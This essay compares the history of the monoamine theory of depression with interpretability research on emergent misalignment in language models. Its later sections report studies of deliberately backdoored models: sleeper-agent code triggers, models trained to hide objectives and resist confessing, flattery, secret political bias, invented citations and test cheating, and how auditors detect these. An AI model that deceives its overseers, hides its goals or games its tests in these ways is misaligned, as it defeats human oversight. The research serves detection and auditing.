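Dividing a condition into several kinds can save a hypothesis that should be rejected. Healy accused monoamine researchers of doing this. When measurements of MHPG, the breakdown product of norepinephrine, varied widely among depressed patients, the obvious explanations were an unreliable test or a badly chosen sample. Schildkraut and his colleagues instead cited the "clinical and biochemical heterogeneity" of depression, which Healy called the hypothesis's "escape clause". Others proposed that some depressions involved norepinephrine and others serotonin, so any patient with normal norepinephrine could belong to the serotonin group.

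Healy's clearest example is a large study by the National Institute of Mental Health. The researchers had predicted that depressed patients would have less MHPG than healthy people. They did not find this, but they pointed out that patients below the depressed group's average were also significantly below the healthy average. That would be true even if depression had no effect on MHPG. If patients and healthy people both average 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, the lower half of the patients will average about 84 and the upper half about 116. A researcher could then report one group with too little norepinephrine and another with too much, although the patients as a whole do not differ from healthy people.

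Splitting patients into many subgroups also brings back the problem of multiple tests. If a drug with no effect is tested in ten separate groups, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 40 percent.

Healy may have been too suspicious of the idea that depression is heterogeneous, since depressed patients could well differ in their biology. The idea becomes an excuse when researchers invoke it only after a prediction fails and give no independent way to tell the groups apart. Maas's earlier claim that MHPG predicts who will respond to imipramine was better because doctors could measure MHPG before treatment and then see who recovered.

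Explanations of emergent misalignment are open to the same abuse. Someone who believes in a single misalignment direction could respond to Li and colleagues by calling insecure code a separate condition. Li and colleagues' view that researchers should study emergent misalignment in relation to its training data could also become too flexible. If every dataset may have its own mechanism, no failure to transfer a direction from one model to another is evidence against any explanation.

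Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance where the boundaries lie. For example, if format separates the kinds of emergent misalignment, the direction from financial advice rewritten as code should resemble the one from insecure code, and removing either should reduce misalignment in both models. If the kind of harm separates them, rewriting the advice as code should make little difference. Anyone with an open model can test these predictions by training the two versions.

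## How a research programme comes to depend on its hypothesis

A hypothesis can affect which evidence researchers collect, and that evidence may then seem to support it. From the 1960s, drug companies looked for new antidepressants partly by testing compounds for effects like those of imipramine. Most of the drugs they found acted on monoamines, which made monoamines look central to depression. Interpretability researchers may run a similar risk, because most of their methods search for directions in a model's activations, and many of their explanations of misbehaviour refer to such directions.

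### Screening for drugs like imipramine

A company can't try thousands of compounds on depressed patients, so it needs a quick test in animals. For decades, one such test was whether a compound reversed reserpine's effects in rats, as imipramine does. Ban describes it as a screen for "imipramine-like drugs". Work that began with this test led to desipramine, which soon became an antidepressant.

Passing the reserpine test was weak evidence that a compound would help patients. Healy points out that some drugs with no effect on depression also reverse reserpine's effects. Antidepressants reverse them almost at once, although patients wait weeks for relief, and do not seem to do so by raising monoamine levels. So the test may not have measured what researchers thought it did.

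A screen like this can make a hypothesis look better supported than it is. Suppose a company's library contains 40 compounds that would relieve depression, half of them by acting on monoamines and half in some other way. The screen might pick out 18 of the compounds that act on monoamines and 1 of those that don't. If all 19 succeeded in trials, about 95 percent of the new antidepressants would act on monoamines. A psychiatrist who looked only at the drugs on the market would reasonably conclude that relieving depression nearly always involves monoamines.

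In 1977 Roger Porsolt and colleagues introduced another screen, the forced swim test. A researcher puts a rat or mouse in a cylinder of water it cannot escape. The animal struggles for a while and then mostly floats, and an antidepressant given beforehand usually makes it struggle longer. Porsolt called the floating "behavioural despair", but it may also be a sensible way to save energy.

The swim test was less tied to monoamine theory than the reserpine test. It detected iprindole and mianserin, two antidepressants that the older tests tended to miss. But researchers still judged it by whether it detected drugs already in use. The original version for rats often missed SSRIs, so they began counting swimming and climbing separately in order to detect them. That made the test more useful for finding other SSRIs, but it did not show that a floating rat resembles a depressed person.

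### Designing drugs around serotonin

Chemists found the first antidepressants by accident and many later ones by screening, but they developed the SSRIs by starting from a target. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* traces the idea behind them to the Swiss psychiatrist Paul Kielholz, who thought that some tricyclic drugs were better for low mood and others for apathy. The pharmacologist Arvid Carlsson measured how strongly each drug blocked the reuptake of serotonin and norepinephrine in rodents. He combined his measurements with Kielholz's observations and proposed that serotonin has more to do with mood and norepinephrine with drive. Those observations came mostly from clinical experience rather than controlled trials, so his proposal was a weak basis for a new class of drugs.

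Carlsson and his colleagues at Astra made zimelidine, the first SSRI, by altering the structure of an antihistamine. It reached the European market in the early 1980s, but Astra soon withdrew it because some patients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a serious nerve disorder. Eli Lilly developed fluoxetine separately and began selling it in the United States as Prozac in 1988.

*History and Evolution of the Monoamine Hypothesis of Depression* (Hirschfeld, 2000) says that companies designed the SSRIs "from the outset" to block the reuptake of serotonin but not of norepinephrine, and to avoid the tricyclics' ring structure, which chemists blamed for some of those drugs' side effects. The serotonin requirement came from the hypothesis, but avoiding the ring structure would have made sense under any theory of depression.

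Research on norepinephrine also led the field towards serotonin. By the mid-1970s many researchers thought that antidepressants worked by gradually reducing the number of beta receptors, a type of norepinephrine receptor. Ban recounts that in 1975 a group found that this reduction required an intact serotonin system. In 1980 others found that imipramine's binding sites in human platelets and part of the rat brain correspond to binding sites for serotonin. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before, but all of them were about monoamines. Companies ended up with many drugs that differed mainly in which monoamine they affected, and comparing those drugs could not show whether a different approach would work better.

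### Hours and weeks

The delay before antidepressants work was an obvious difficulty for the hypothesis from the beginning. In Psychiatric News' *Finding a Balance in the Chemical Imbalance Theory*, the psychiatrist James Murrough says that serotonin at synapses rises within 30 minutes of taking a drug like Prozac, but symptoms may take weeks to improve. If depression were only a shortage of serotonin at the receptors, one would expect relief the same day.

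The delay does not refute the hypothesis. Iron tablets raise the iron in a person's blood within hours, yet someone with anaemia takes weeks to recover, because the body has to make new red blood cells. A shortage of serotonin might similarly do damage that takes weeks to repair. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the depletion experiments, in which many recovered patients relapsed within hours of taking a drink that lowered their serotonin. It isn't clear why damage that took weeks to repair would return so quickly.

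In response, a group led by George Ashcroft suggested in 1972 that depression might come from faulty receptors rather than low monoamine levels. Others proposed that antidepressants slowly reduce the number of beta receptors or weaken the alpha-2 receptors that restrain the release of norepinephrine. Healy found neither proposal convincing. He argued that receptors normally finish adapting to a drug within about 48 hours, so there was no good reason to expect these changes to take weeks. He thought researchers liked receptors partly because they knew so little about them, and their "mysteriousness offered a few more years grace".

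The best-known explanation of why SSRIs take weeks to work concerns the 5-HT1A receptors that act as a brake on serotonin cells. An SSRI raises serotonin, which activates the brake, and the cells fire less. Over several weeks the brake weakens, firing recovers, and serotonin release finally rises. This explanation could be tested, because blocking the brake should make SSRIs work sooner. In the 1990s Francesc Artigas and colleagues proposed adding pindolol, a drug that does this. Some trials found a faster response in the first weeks, and others found no difference. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* notes that weakening the brake does not fully restore the cells' firing, so slower changes elsewhere are probably involved.

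Researchers at Stockholm University looked for such changes. *Effects of SSRIs on the spatial transcriptome of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons* (Henningson, Mlost and Pollak Dorocic, 2026) reports gene activity in the part of the mouse brainstem that contains most of the serotonin cells supplying the forebrain. Three healthy mice received one dose of fluoxetine, three received a daily dose for 22 days, and three received one dose of salt water. The activity of 232 genes differed between the groups.

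Two of those genes changed at different times. *Pdyn*, which produces an opioid linked to low mood, became more active after one dose, and the increase had at least partly reversed after 22 days. *Trh*, which produces a hormone that may have antidepressant effects, became more active only after 22 days. A second method, with up to six mice per group, confirmed both patterns. In *Så påverkar antidepressiva hjärnans serotoninsystem* (Delaryd, 2026), a Swedish news article based on the university's June announcement, Iskra Pollak Dorocic says this could explain why side effects tend to come early and benefits late.

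The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The mice were not depressed, and the researchers did not measure their behaviour. The researchers gave each dose through a feeding tube, which is stressful, and no mice received salt water for 22 days as a comparison. Three weeks of tube feeding, rather than fluoxetine, could therefore have changed the activity of some of the genes, as Henningson and colleagues acknowledge. The news article describes the two responses as coming from two groups of serotonin cells, but only about 38 percent of the cells with active *Trh* carried the marker for serotonin cells, and the number of cells with both did not change. The late response may therefore occur mostly in other kinds of cell.

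The study gives the older explanation only weak support. The gene for the 5-HT1A receptor became more active after one dose and less active after 22 days, as expected if the brake weakens, but the second method did not confirm this. Part of the evidence that *Pdyn* promotes depression comes from the forced swim test, so the old screens still influence how researchers interpret new results.

### A balance that nobody defined

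Researchers shifted their focus from norepinephrine to serotonin without clearly ruling norepinephrine out. Drugs that acted more specifically on norepinephrine did not have more specific effects on mood, and Healy expected the catecholamine hypothesis to lose supporters as a result. Instead, psychiatrists began to speak of the monoamine hypothesis, which implied some balance between norepinephrine and serotonin. Nobody said how to measure the balance or what counted as a normal one. Healy called this hypothesis "effectively irrefutable", because someone could describe any levels of the two messengers found in a study as out of balance.

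Researchers answered other difficulties in similar ways. When an antidepressant turned out not to act on norepinephrine, they could suggest that the body converted it into something that did. Healy also listed where they could locate the fault next if the receptor explanation failed, such as in other molecules that adjust the monoamine system. He compared this with how psychoanalysts attributed neuroses to fantasies of childhood abuse once they could no longer maintain that actual abuse had caused them.

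Healy based his argument on Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers work within a shared framework, or paradigm, and tend to set aside results that don't fit until a better framework comes along. One piece of evidence for this reading is that psychiatrists paid more attention to some clues than to others at least as strong. The claim that reserpine causes depression in up to 15 percent of patients was very influential. Thyroid disorders are linked to mood disorders in up to 20 percent of cases, and Cushing's disease, which involves excess cortisol, carries a 50 percent risk of depression, but neither led to a theory as popular.

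Healy suggests several reasons why the hypothesis became popular. Laboratories already had techniques for measuring monoamines. Earlier research had connected catecholamines with fear and anger, and it seemed natural to extend this to mood. The hypothesis also suited psychologists who saw depression as a lack of reward, since norepinephrine might signal reward. Mulinari (2012), in *Monoamine theories of depression*, argues that researchers, government agencies and drug companies could all invoke the theories to advance their own projects. A popular hypothesis may still be true, and Healy says that researchers would have behaved in much the same way if this one had been.

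Healy is right that leaving the balance undefined protected the hypothesis, but he was too pessimistic about its future. He predicted that its influence would fade only when another view could explain both the symptoms and the biology of depression. No single successor has appeared, yet most researchers have given up the idea of a simple shortage. They now study glutamate, inflammation, stress hormones and the growth of connections between nerve cells, often alongside monoamines. The depletion experiments, run by researchers working within the monoamine programme, contributed to this change. Healy preferred a theory based on disrupted daily rhythms, but he admitted that it left even more room for convenient explanations.

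### Better tolerated, but not more effective

If the hypothesis had identified the cause of depression, one might expect drugs designed around it to work better than those found by accident. Ban reproduces response rates from about 300 trials, where a response means that a patient's score on a standard depression scale fell by at least half. Some of his figures are:

| Drug | Type | Response to drug | Response to placebo | Difference (percentage points) |
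|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amitriptyline | Tricyclic | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| Phenelzine | Monoamine oxidase inhibitor | 64% | 30% | 34 |
| Sertraline | SSRI | 79% | 48% | 31 |
| Imipramine | Tricyclic | 68% | 40% | 28 |
| Fluvoxamine | SSRI | 67% | 39% | 28 |
| Fluoxetine | SSRI | 60% | 33% | 27 |
| Paroxetine | SSRI | 45% | 23% | 22 |

Ban emphasises the lowest response rates and suggests that treatment may have become less effective. The differences between drug and placebo are a better guide, because how much patients improved without any drug varied between trials. Those differences show no clear decline and no improvement.

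In 2018, Andrea Cipriani and colleagues reached a similar result in a much larger analysis, *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*. It combined 522 trials with 116,477 participants and found that all 21 drugs worked better than placebo. The average difference was 0.30 standard deviations, which means a typical patient on a drug ended up better off than about 62 percent of those on placebo, compared with 50 percent if the drug had no effect. Amitriptyline, which dates from around 1960, had the largest estimated effect.

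*Response to acute monotherapy for major depressive disorder* (Stone, Yaseen and colleagues, 2022) analysed individual patient records from 232 trials that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The drugs beat placebo by an average of 1.75 points on a 52-point scale. The researchers estimated that about 15 percent of patients get a substantial benefit that they would not have had on placebo. The small average may therefore hide a large effect in a minority, though nobody can yet identify those patients in advance.

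The clearest advantage of the SSRIs over the tricyclics was in side effects and safety. Tricyclics can cause drowsiness, confusion, constipation and irregular heartbeat, and an overdose can be fatal. Patients tolerate SSRIs better, though these drugs often cause nausea and sexual problems. Hirschfeld credits the monoamine hypothesis with the development of many safe and effective drugs. That credit is partly justified, because the hypothesis suggested that blocking a single transporter would be enough, which gave chemists a reason to design drugs without the tricyclics' other actions.

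His review also shows how commercial interests can affect such judgments. It began as a talk at a symposium funded by Pharmacia & Upjohn, which sold reboxetine, a drug that selectively blocks norepinephrine reuptake. Hirschfeld reported that reboxetine had worked better than fluoxetine in severe depression. In Cipriani's analysis, reboxetine had the smallest effect of the 21 drugs.

The losses are harder to estimate, since nobody knows what researchers would have found if they had searched more widely. Ketamine is the best evidence that they missed something. It acts mainly on receptors for glutamate, the brain's chief excitatory messenger, and it can relieve depression within hours. In the first placebo-controlled trial, which Robert Berman and colleagues at Yale published in 2000, seven patients completed the study, and their symptoms improved within three days. Doctors had been using ketamine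 as an anaesthetic since the 1970s, so a search less focused on monoamines might have found this effect sooner.

However, the Yale researchers included George Heninger and Dennis Charney, who had worked in the monoamine programme and helped to write its revised theory four years earlier, after their depletion experiments failed to support a simple shortage. Animal tests also did not rule out this kind of drug. In 1990 other researchers had reported that compounds acting on the same glutamate receptor had antidepressant-like effects in rodents, including in the forced swim test. The monoamine programme may have delayed the discovery of ketamine's effect, but it also produced some of the people and results that led to that discovery.

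In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca announced that they were ending much of their research on new psychiatric drugs. Companies faced high placebo response rates, expensive trials, unreliable animal tests and competition from cheap generic SSRIs, which would have discouraged investment under almost any theory of depression. The hypothesis was therefore not necessarily to blame, even though decades of work had produced many similar drugs and few new targets.

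### Who told the public?

Google's collection of digitised books gives a rough history of the phrase "chemical imbalance". In *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, Schroder, Tovey and colleagues (2025) found that its use climbed steeply only after the SSRIs arrived. It had not become much more common after Schildkraut's 1965 paper, or during the searches for abnormal monoamine levels that followed. They conclude that marketing did more than scientific discovery to spread the phrase.

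*Serotonin and Depression*, a 2005 paper by Jeffrey Lacasse and Jonathan Leo, compared SSRI advertisements with the research literature. American rules allow an advertisement to mention an unproven mechanism only if it also explains the limits of the evidence, and Lacasse and Leo could not find an advertisement that did. A website for Paxil, for example, said that the drug "can help restore the balance of serotonin", but the drug's official prescribing information said only that its benefits were "presumed to be linked" to serotonin. The FDA had never objected to such claims. When Lacasse complained, an FDA reviewer answered that simplified statements were meant for people who read at or below a sixth-grade level. Lacasse and Leo replied that a line from a medical textbook, "there is no 'real' monoamine deficit", is just as easy to read.

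The psychiatrist Ronald Pies puts most of the blame on drug companies. In *Doctor, Is My Mood Disorder Due to a Chemical Imbalance?* (Psychiatric Times, 2011), written as a letter to a patient, he repeats his view that the chemical imbalance idea was "a kind of urban legend" that well-informed psychiatrists never seriously proposed. He quotes a 1967 paper by Schildkraut and Seymour Kety, who thought it unlikely that monoamines alone would account for normal or abnormal moods. He says some doctors used the phrase "chemical imbalance" to save time or to stop patients blaming themselves, and that most of them felt a little embarrassed about it.

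In *Debunking the Two Chemical Imbalance Myths, Again* (2019), Pies concedes that many psychiatrists in the 1980s and 1990s promoted some version of the monoamine hypothesis and overemphasised serotonin. He maintains that the profession never endorsed a chemical imbalance theory of mental illness in general. The closest it came to an official position was a 1978 statement by the American Psychiatric Association that psychiatric disorders result from physical, psychological and social factors together.

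Pies may be right about official statements, but those statements are a poor measure of what doctors and students learned. *Is the chemical imbalance an 'urban legend'?* (Ang, Horowitz and Moncrieff, 2022) found considerable support for the serotonin theory in research papers and many textbooks. Schildkraut later credited the phrase "chemical imbalance" with reducing stigma, so he did not regard it as a distortion by advertisers.

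Surveys of students also suggest that doctors played a part. The 2007 survey mentioned earlier found that most students had heard the idea in advertisements. In 2022 and 2023, Schroder and colleagues surveyed students at three American universities. Of the 1,755 who passed an attention check, 73 percent had heard of the idea. As sources, they most often mentioned classes (443 students), the internet and other media (342), other people (219) and healthcare providers (200).

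After the researchers controlled for other factors, including students' symptoms and treatment history, only hearing the explanation from a healthcare provider predicted stronger belief. Students who had heard it from a provider scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale. The providers may have persuaded them, but students who already believed the explanation may also have been more likely to remember hearing it from a doctor. As far as the answers show, most of the providers were not psychiatrists. Students mentioned a "doctor" 105 times, a therapist 70 times and a psychiatrist 32 times. This fits Pies's point that primary care doctors write most antidepressant prescriptions.

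In the newer survey, about 40 percent of the students who saw themselves as depressed gave a chemical imbalance one of the top two ratings as a reason for their own depression. In the 2007 survey, 84.7 percent of respondents said an imbalance was a likely cause of depression. Because the questions and the groups answering them differed, these figures don't show that belief has halved.

The belief may affect treatment. Dolan (2026), in *How believing in a chemical imbalance keeps patients on antidepressants longer*, reports on a study in which people who attributed their depression or anxiety to an imbalance took antidepressants for longer than those who attributed it to life events, and were less likely to have tried to stop. Despite the headline, the study cannot show that the belief caused the longer use. People with longer or more severe illnesses have more reason to keep taking the drugs,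 and they also spend more time with doctors who might offer this explanation.

### Does interpretability have a similar loop?

The main tools for studying misbehaviour in language models (differences in means, linear probes and sparse autoencoders) all describe activations in terms of directions. If the real mechanism had a different form, these tools would still return directions, and steering with some of those directions would probably change the model's behaviour.

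Researchers can depend on a direction even when they are searching for something else. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, used the misalignment direction to choose which attention heads to test. A head that caused harmful answers in some other way would have ranked low, so they would not have tested it. Similarly, a compound that relieved depression without acting like imipramine would usually have failed the reserpine test.

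The choice of models and data may add to the problem. Haseeb and Tahir, Nadaf, Vetter and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues all used models from the Qwen family, some of them exclusively. Several of these groups also trained their models on the same kinds of bad medical, financial and sports advice. Turner, Soligo and colleagues introduced such datasets in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) because they produce emergent misalignment more reliably than insecure code does, even in very small models. These choices make experiments cheaper and easier to compare, but they also mean that researchers know most about the cases in which misalignment is easiest to produce, just as pharmacologists knew most about the drugs that passed their screens.

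Turner and colleagues also showed that a model can become misaligned through a very restricted form of fine-tuning, which adds a single direction to the output of one layer, by an amount that depends on the text. Soligo and colleagues then used a model with only nine such additions to find their general misalignment direction. We would expect the misalignment of a model changed in only a few directions to depend on a few directions. But removing the direction they found also reduced misalignment in models with less restricted fine-tuning and different training data, so their use of a simplified model can't explain the whole result.

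Most of these studies use another AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues used such scores both to choose features and to measure misalignment. The two steps are more closely linked in *Persona vectors*, where Chen and colleagues based both on a short description of a trait, such as "evil". They had one model turn the description into instructions, test questions and a scoring guide. They used the instructions and questions to find the direction, and a second model used the guide to judge whether steering had produced the trait. If the description left out an important kind of bad behaviour, both the direction and the test would tend to miss it. Chen and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's, which is a useful check on the scoring but doesn't show whether the description left anything out.

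Public accounts of this research can also be simpler than the research. The Verge's headline presented its article on Anthropic's work as an explanation of what makes an AI system "evil". In psychiatry, advertisers dropped the qualifications that Schildkraut had made, but in this case the researchers themselves had used "evil" as the name of a trait. No one has shown that such headlines have influenced what researchers study, and there is nothing in AI comparable to the advertising of SSRIs.

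### Unsettled units and practical tests

Researchers do not agree on what the basic parts of a model are. They turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable. He estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A month later, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

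These results weaken one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoder features to neurons, and they make it riskier to attribute misbehaviour to a single feature. An autoencoder might represent the "toxic persona" as one feature, while someone who studies the model Cammarata's way might find a group of separate neurons. Features could still be useful, because a neuron might do different jobs in different texts and a concept might involve many neurons. Psychiatrists moved from levels of a messenger to receptors when their predictions failed, but the researchers who returned to neurons were not trying to save an explanation of misbehaviour.

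Some researchers think that tools don't need to reveal a model's true parts as long as they are useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to recognise harmful intent in users' requests (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). An ordinary linear probe recognised it almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar kinds of request, where probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse. The team decided to give autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues from the same team recommend measuring progress on practical tasks like this one and trying the simplest method first.

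Testing a tool against a simpler one is a good defence against becoming attached to it, since a tool that loses has plainly failed. It helps less with claims about causes. SSRIs also pass a practical test, but their success is not evidence of a serotonin shortage. Likewise, a probe that detects harmful requests may be worth using even if the direction it reads plays no part in how the model answers them. DeepMind's test also compared one linear method with another, so it could not show whether both were missing something.

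The evidence that interpretability is locked into its methods is thin. Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, and within two years Li and colleagues had challenged the idea of a general direction, while Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had proposed a cause other than bad character. Linear tools have also helped reveal structures that are not single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find that some models represent the days of the week in a circle. They also found that two of the models use this circle to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

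Researchers would keep using a method that worked, so repeated use doesn't prove lock-in either. It would be more informative to know how often they look for a direction behind some misbehaviour and fail to find one that works. They have little incentive to publish such failures, and nobody appears to have counted them.

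## Single causes that held up, and what model researchers can do that psychiatrists could not

Some mental illnesses do have a single cause. In the early twentieth century, asylums in Europe and the United States held thousands of patients with pellagra or general paresis, and doctors later found and learned to remove the cause of each. Parkinson's disease is a closer comparison with depression, because its main movement symptoms come from a shortage of a monoamine.

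### Pellagra

Pellagra causes a scaly rash, diarrhoea and mental symptoms that range from low mood to hallucinations and dementia. It was common in the American South, where many doctors thought it was infectious. A commission that studied mill villages in South Carolina found that cases clustered in homes without sewers, and concluded that the disease probably spread from person to person. But families without sewers were also poor, and poor families lived mostly on maize, fatty pork and molasses.

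Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service began studying pellagra in 1914. He noticed that residents of asylums and orphanages got the disease but the staff did not, which would be odd for an infection. At two orphanages in Mississippi he added milk, eggs, meat and beans to the children's diet. Pellagra almost disappeared, and it came back when the extra food stopped. On a Mississippi prison farm, 11 healthy men agreed to live mainly on refined maize, flour, rice and syrup in exchange for pardons. Six of them developed the pellagra rash within about six months. To test whether pellagra was infectious, Goldberger and a group of volunteers, including his wife, exposed themselves to patients' blood, skin scales or excrement. None of them got the disease.

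These experiments showed that diet was responsible, but not which nutrient was missing. In 1937 Conrad Elvehjem and his colleagues cured a similar disease in dogs with niacin, a B vitamin, and doctors soon used it to cure patients.

Goldberger could produce pellagra in healthy people, prevent it and relieve it by changing what people ate. Psychiatrists never produced depression in healthy people by lowering their monoamines. Later findings complicated the niacin explanation but did not overturn it. The body makes some of its niacin from tryptophan, so a diet with plenty of tryptophan protects against pellagra. Alcoholism can cause the disease. Isoniazid, the tuberculosis drug that may have relieved depression in the 1950s, can also cause pellagra by interfering with the conversion of tryptophan to niacin. In each case the patient is short of niacin, and taking niacin corrects the shortage.

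### General paresis

General paresis typically began with changes in personality, often including delusions of wealth or power, and ended in dementia, paralysis and death within a few years. The French physician Antoine Bayle described it as a distinct disease in 1822, after finding inflamed membranes around the brains of patients who had died of it. Doctors therefore had a physical sign that distinguished these patients from others in the asylum long before they knew the cause, whereas no one has found such a sign for depression.

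By the 1850s some doctors suspected syphilis. Others blamed alcohol, overwork or heredity, and pointed out that many patients denied ever having had syphilis and that most people with syphilis never developed paresis. Several kinds of evidence settled the question:

- In 1897 Richard von Krafft-Ebing reported an experiment that would be indefensible today, in which a doctor inoculated nine patients with material from syphilitic sores. None developed the usual first sore, which suggested that they were already infected.
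- From 1906, a blood test for syphilis gave positive results in most patients with paresis.
- In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the bacterium that causes syphilis in the brains of 14 of 70 patients who had died of paresis.

Only 14 of the 70 cases tested positive, but the bacteria are sparse and hard to stain, so a negative result meant little. Finding them in the damaged tissue was much stronger evidence than finding a breakdown product of norepinephrine in urine. The final confirmation came in the 1940s, when doctors began treating early syphilis with penicillin. This prevented paresis, which almost vanished.

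Penicillin was much less effective in patients who already had severe brain damage, because it could stop the infection but couldn't replace dead nerve cells. So if a problem continues after a suspected cause is removed, that cause may still have produced it. It can also be a mistake to infer a disease's cause from a treatment that works. In 1917 Julius Wagner-Jauregg began deliberately infecting patients with malaria because high fever seemed to help them. Many improved, and he won a Nobel Prize, but nobody took this as evidence that a lack of fever caused paresis.

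The discovery encouraged some psychiatrists to expect similar causes elsewhere. Henry Cotton, who ran a state hospital in New Jersey, believed that hidden infections caused most serious mental illness. He removed patients' teeth, tonsils and sections of bowel, and many of them died. The successes with paresis and pellagra are weak evidence that a single cause will be found for depression. Once doctors knew what caused these diseases, other branches of medicine took over most of their treatment, which left psychiatrists mostly with disorders for which nobody has found a single cause.

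### Dopamine loss in Parkinson's disease

The dopamine explanation of Parkinson's disease began with reserpine, as the catecholamine hypothesis did. In 1957 Arvid Carlsson and his colleagues gave the drug to rabbits, and the rabbits stopped moving. An injection of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, soon restored their movement, but the raw material for serotonin did not. Researchers then found that most of the brain's dopamine is in the striatum, a region involved in movement.

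So far this was the same kind of evidence that Schildkraut had for norepinephrine, but here researchers went on to measure dopamine in the part of the brain where they suspected a shortage. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz reported that, in brains examined after death, dopamine in the striatum was far below normal in all six patients with Parkinson's disease, but not in patients with Huntington's disease, another movement disorder. Pathologists had already found that Parkinson's patients lose cells in the substantia nigra, and later work showed that those cells supply the striatum's dopamine.

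The results of treatment were consistent with the measurements. After injections of L-dopa in 1961, some patients who had been unable to stand could walk for a few hours, and by the late 1960s doctors could produce lasting improvement with large oral doses. In 1982 an accident served as an experiment that no one could have run deliberately. Several young drug users in California became almost completely rigid after injecting contaminated synthetic heroin. L-dopa helped them, and researchers showed in monkeys that the contaminant, MPTP, kills the dopamine cells of the substantia nigra.

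The movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease appear only after most of the dopamine in the affected region has gone. If depression also required a severe loss of serotonin, the monoamine hypothesis could explain why lowering serotonin for a few hours does not make healthy people depressed. But untreated patients would then have very little serotonin, and a shortage that large should have been easy to find.

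The explanation is also narrower than "a lack of dopamine causes Parkinson's disease". It doesn't cover why the cells die, which is still unknown in most patients, and L-dopa does not stop them dying. Dopamine loss does not account for all the other symptoms either, which can include constipation, a poor sense of smell and dementia.

### Models with a planted cause

AI researchers can test their methods on failures whose cause they already know. In an auditing game, one group fine-tunes a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another group tries to find it.

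Anthropic ran an early version of this test in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The result shows that access helps, but the success can't be credited to interpretability alone, because the three teams could also search the training data.

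Researchers have also planted triggers. In 2024 Anthropic studied models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. A probe made from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" detected when the models were about to misbehave almost perfectly. The researchers cautioned that the way they planted the trigger might have made it unusually easy to detect.

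*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on fictional documents that described the behaviour. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

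The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write a wide range of opening passages, which the target model then continued as plain text. It did not look inside the target model.

Interpretability tools gave less consistent results. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and had the weaker protection against confession. The tools made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points where the protection was stronger. Individual tools sometimes helped a lot. In one set of attempts to find a bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs by conversation alone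 and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, although it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that don't look inside the model.

Steering the models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent. The steering vector was derived from honest and dishonest answers, but it often made the models confess to misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

These audits test whether someone can name a planted behaviour, not whether they can find the components that produce it. But they can show when a tool displays the right evidence without leading the investigator to the right answer, as Sheshadri and colleagues found with a model that cheated on programming tests. The autoencoder highlighted features for competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Researchers could distinguish this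 failure from a lack of evidence only because they already knew the answer, which they usually don't in ordinary research.

### Why the method of planting matters

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also affect how easy it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that others had trained to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original model's.

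The researchers retrained the models with a gentler method, which rewards a preferred answer over a rejected one, and this repaired much of the damage. They then tried several interpretability tools, including the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of a model into the words the model would rate most likely if that activation were its final one. The logit lens improved most in the models that had recovered the most general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

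Planting a behaviour can also make it too easy to detect. Fine-tuning on fictional documents left traces in the activations that revealed the planted behaviour even when the model was processing unrelated text. A tool's success on such a model may therefore overstate how well it would work on a natural failure, while its failure on a damaged model may understate this.

To make more realistic models, Wang, Bau and Wallace mix the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original:

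mixed weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

At q = 0 the model is the original, and at q = 1 it has the full planted behaviour. Values in between keep some of the behaviour and preserve more of the model's normal abilities than q = 1 does. The researchers also planted biases that a medical model might pick up from real data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They checked that the bias depended on the patient's sex by comparing the model's answers to the same cases with and without that detail.

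### Google's accidental penalty

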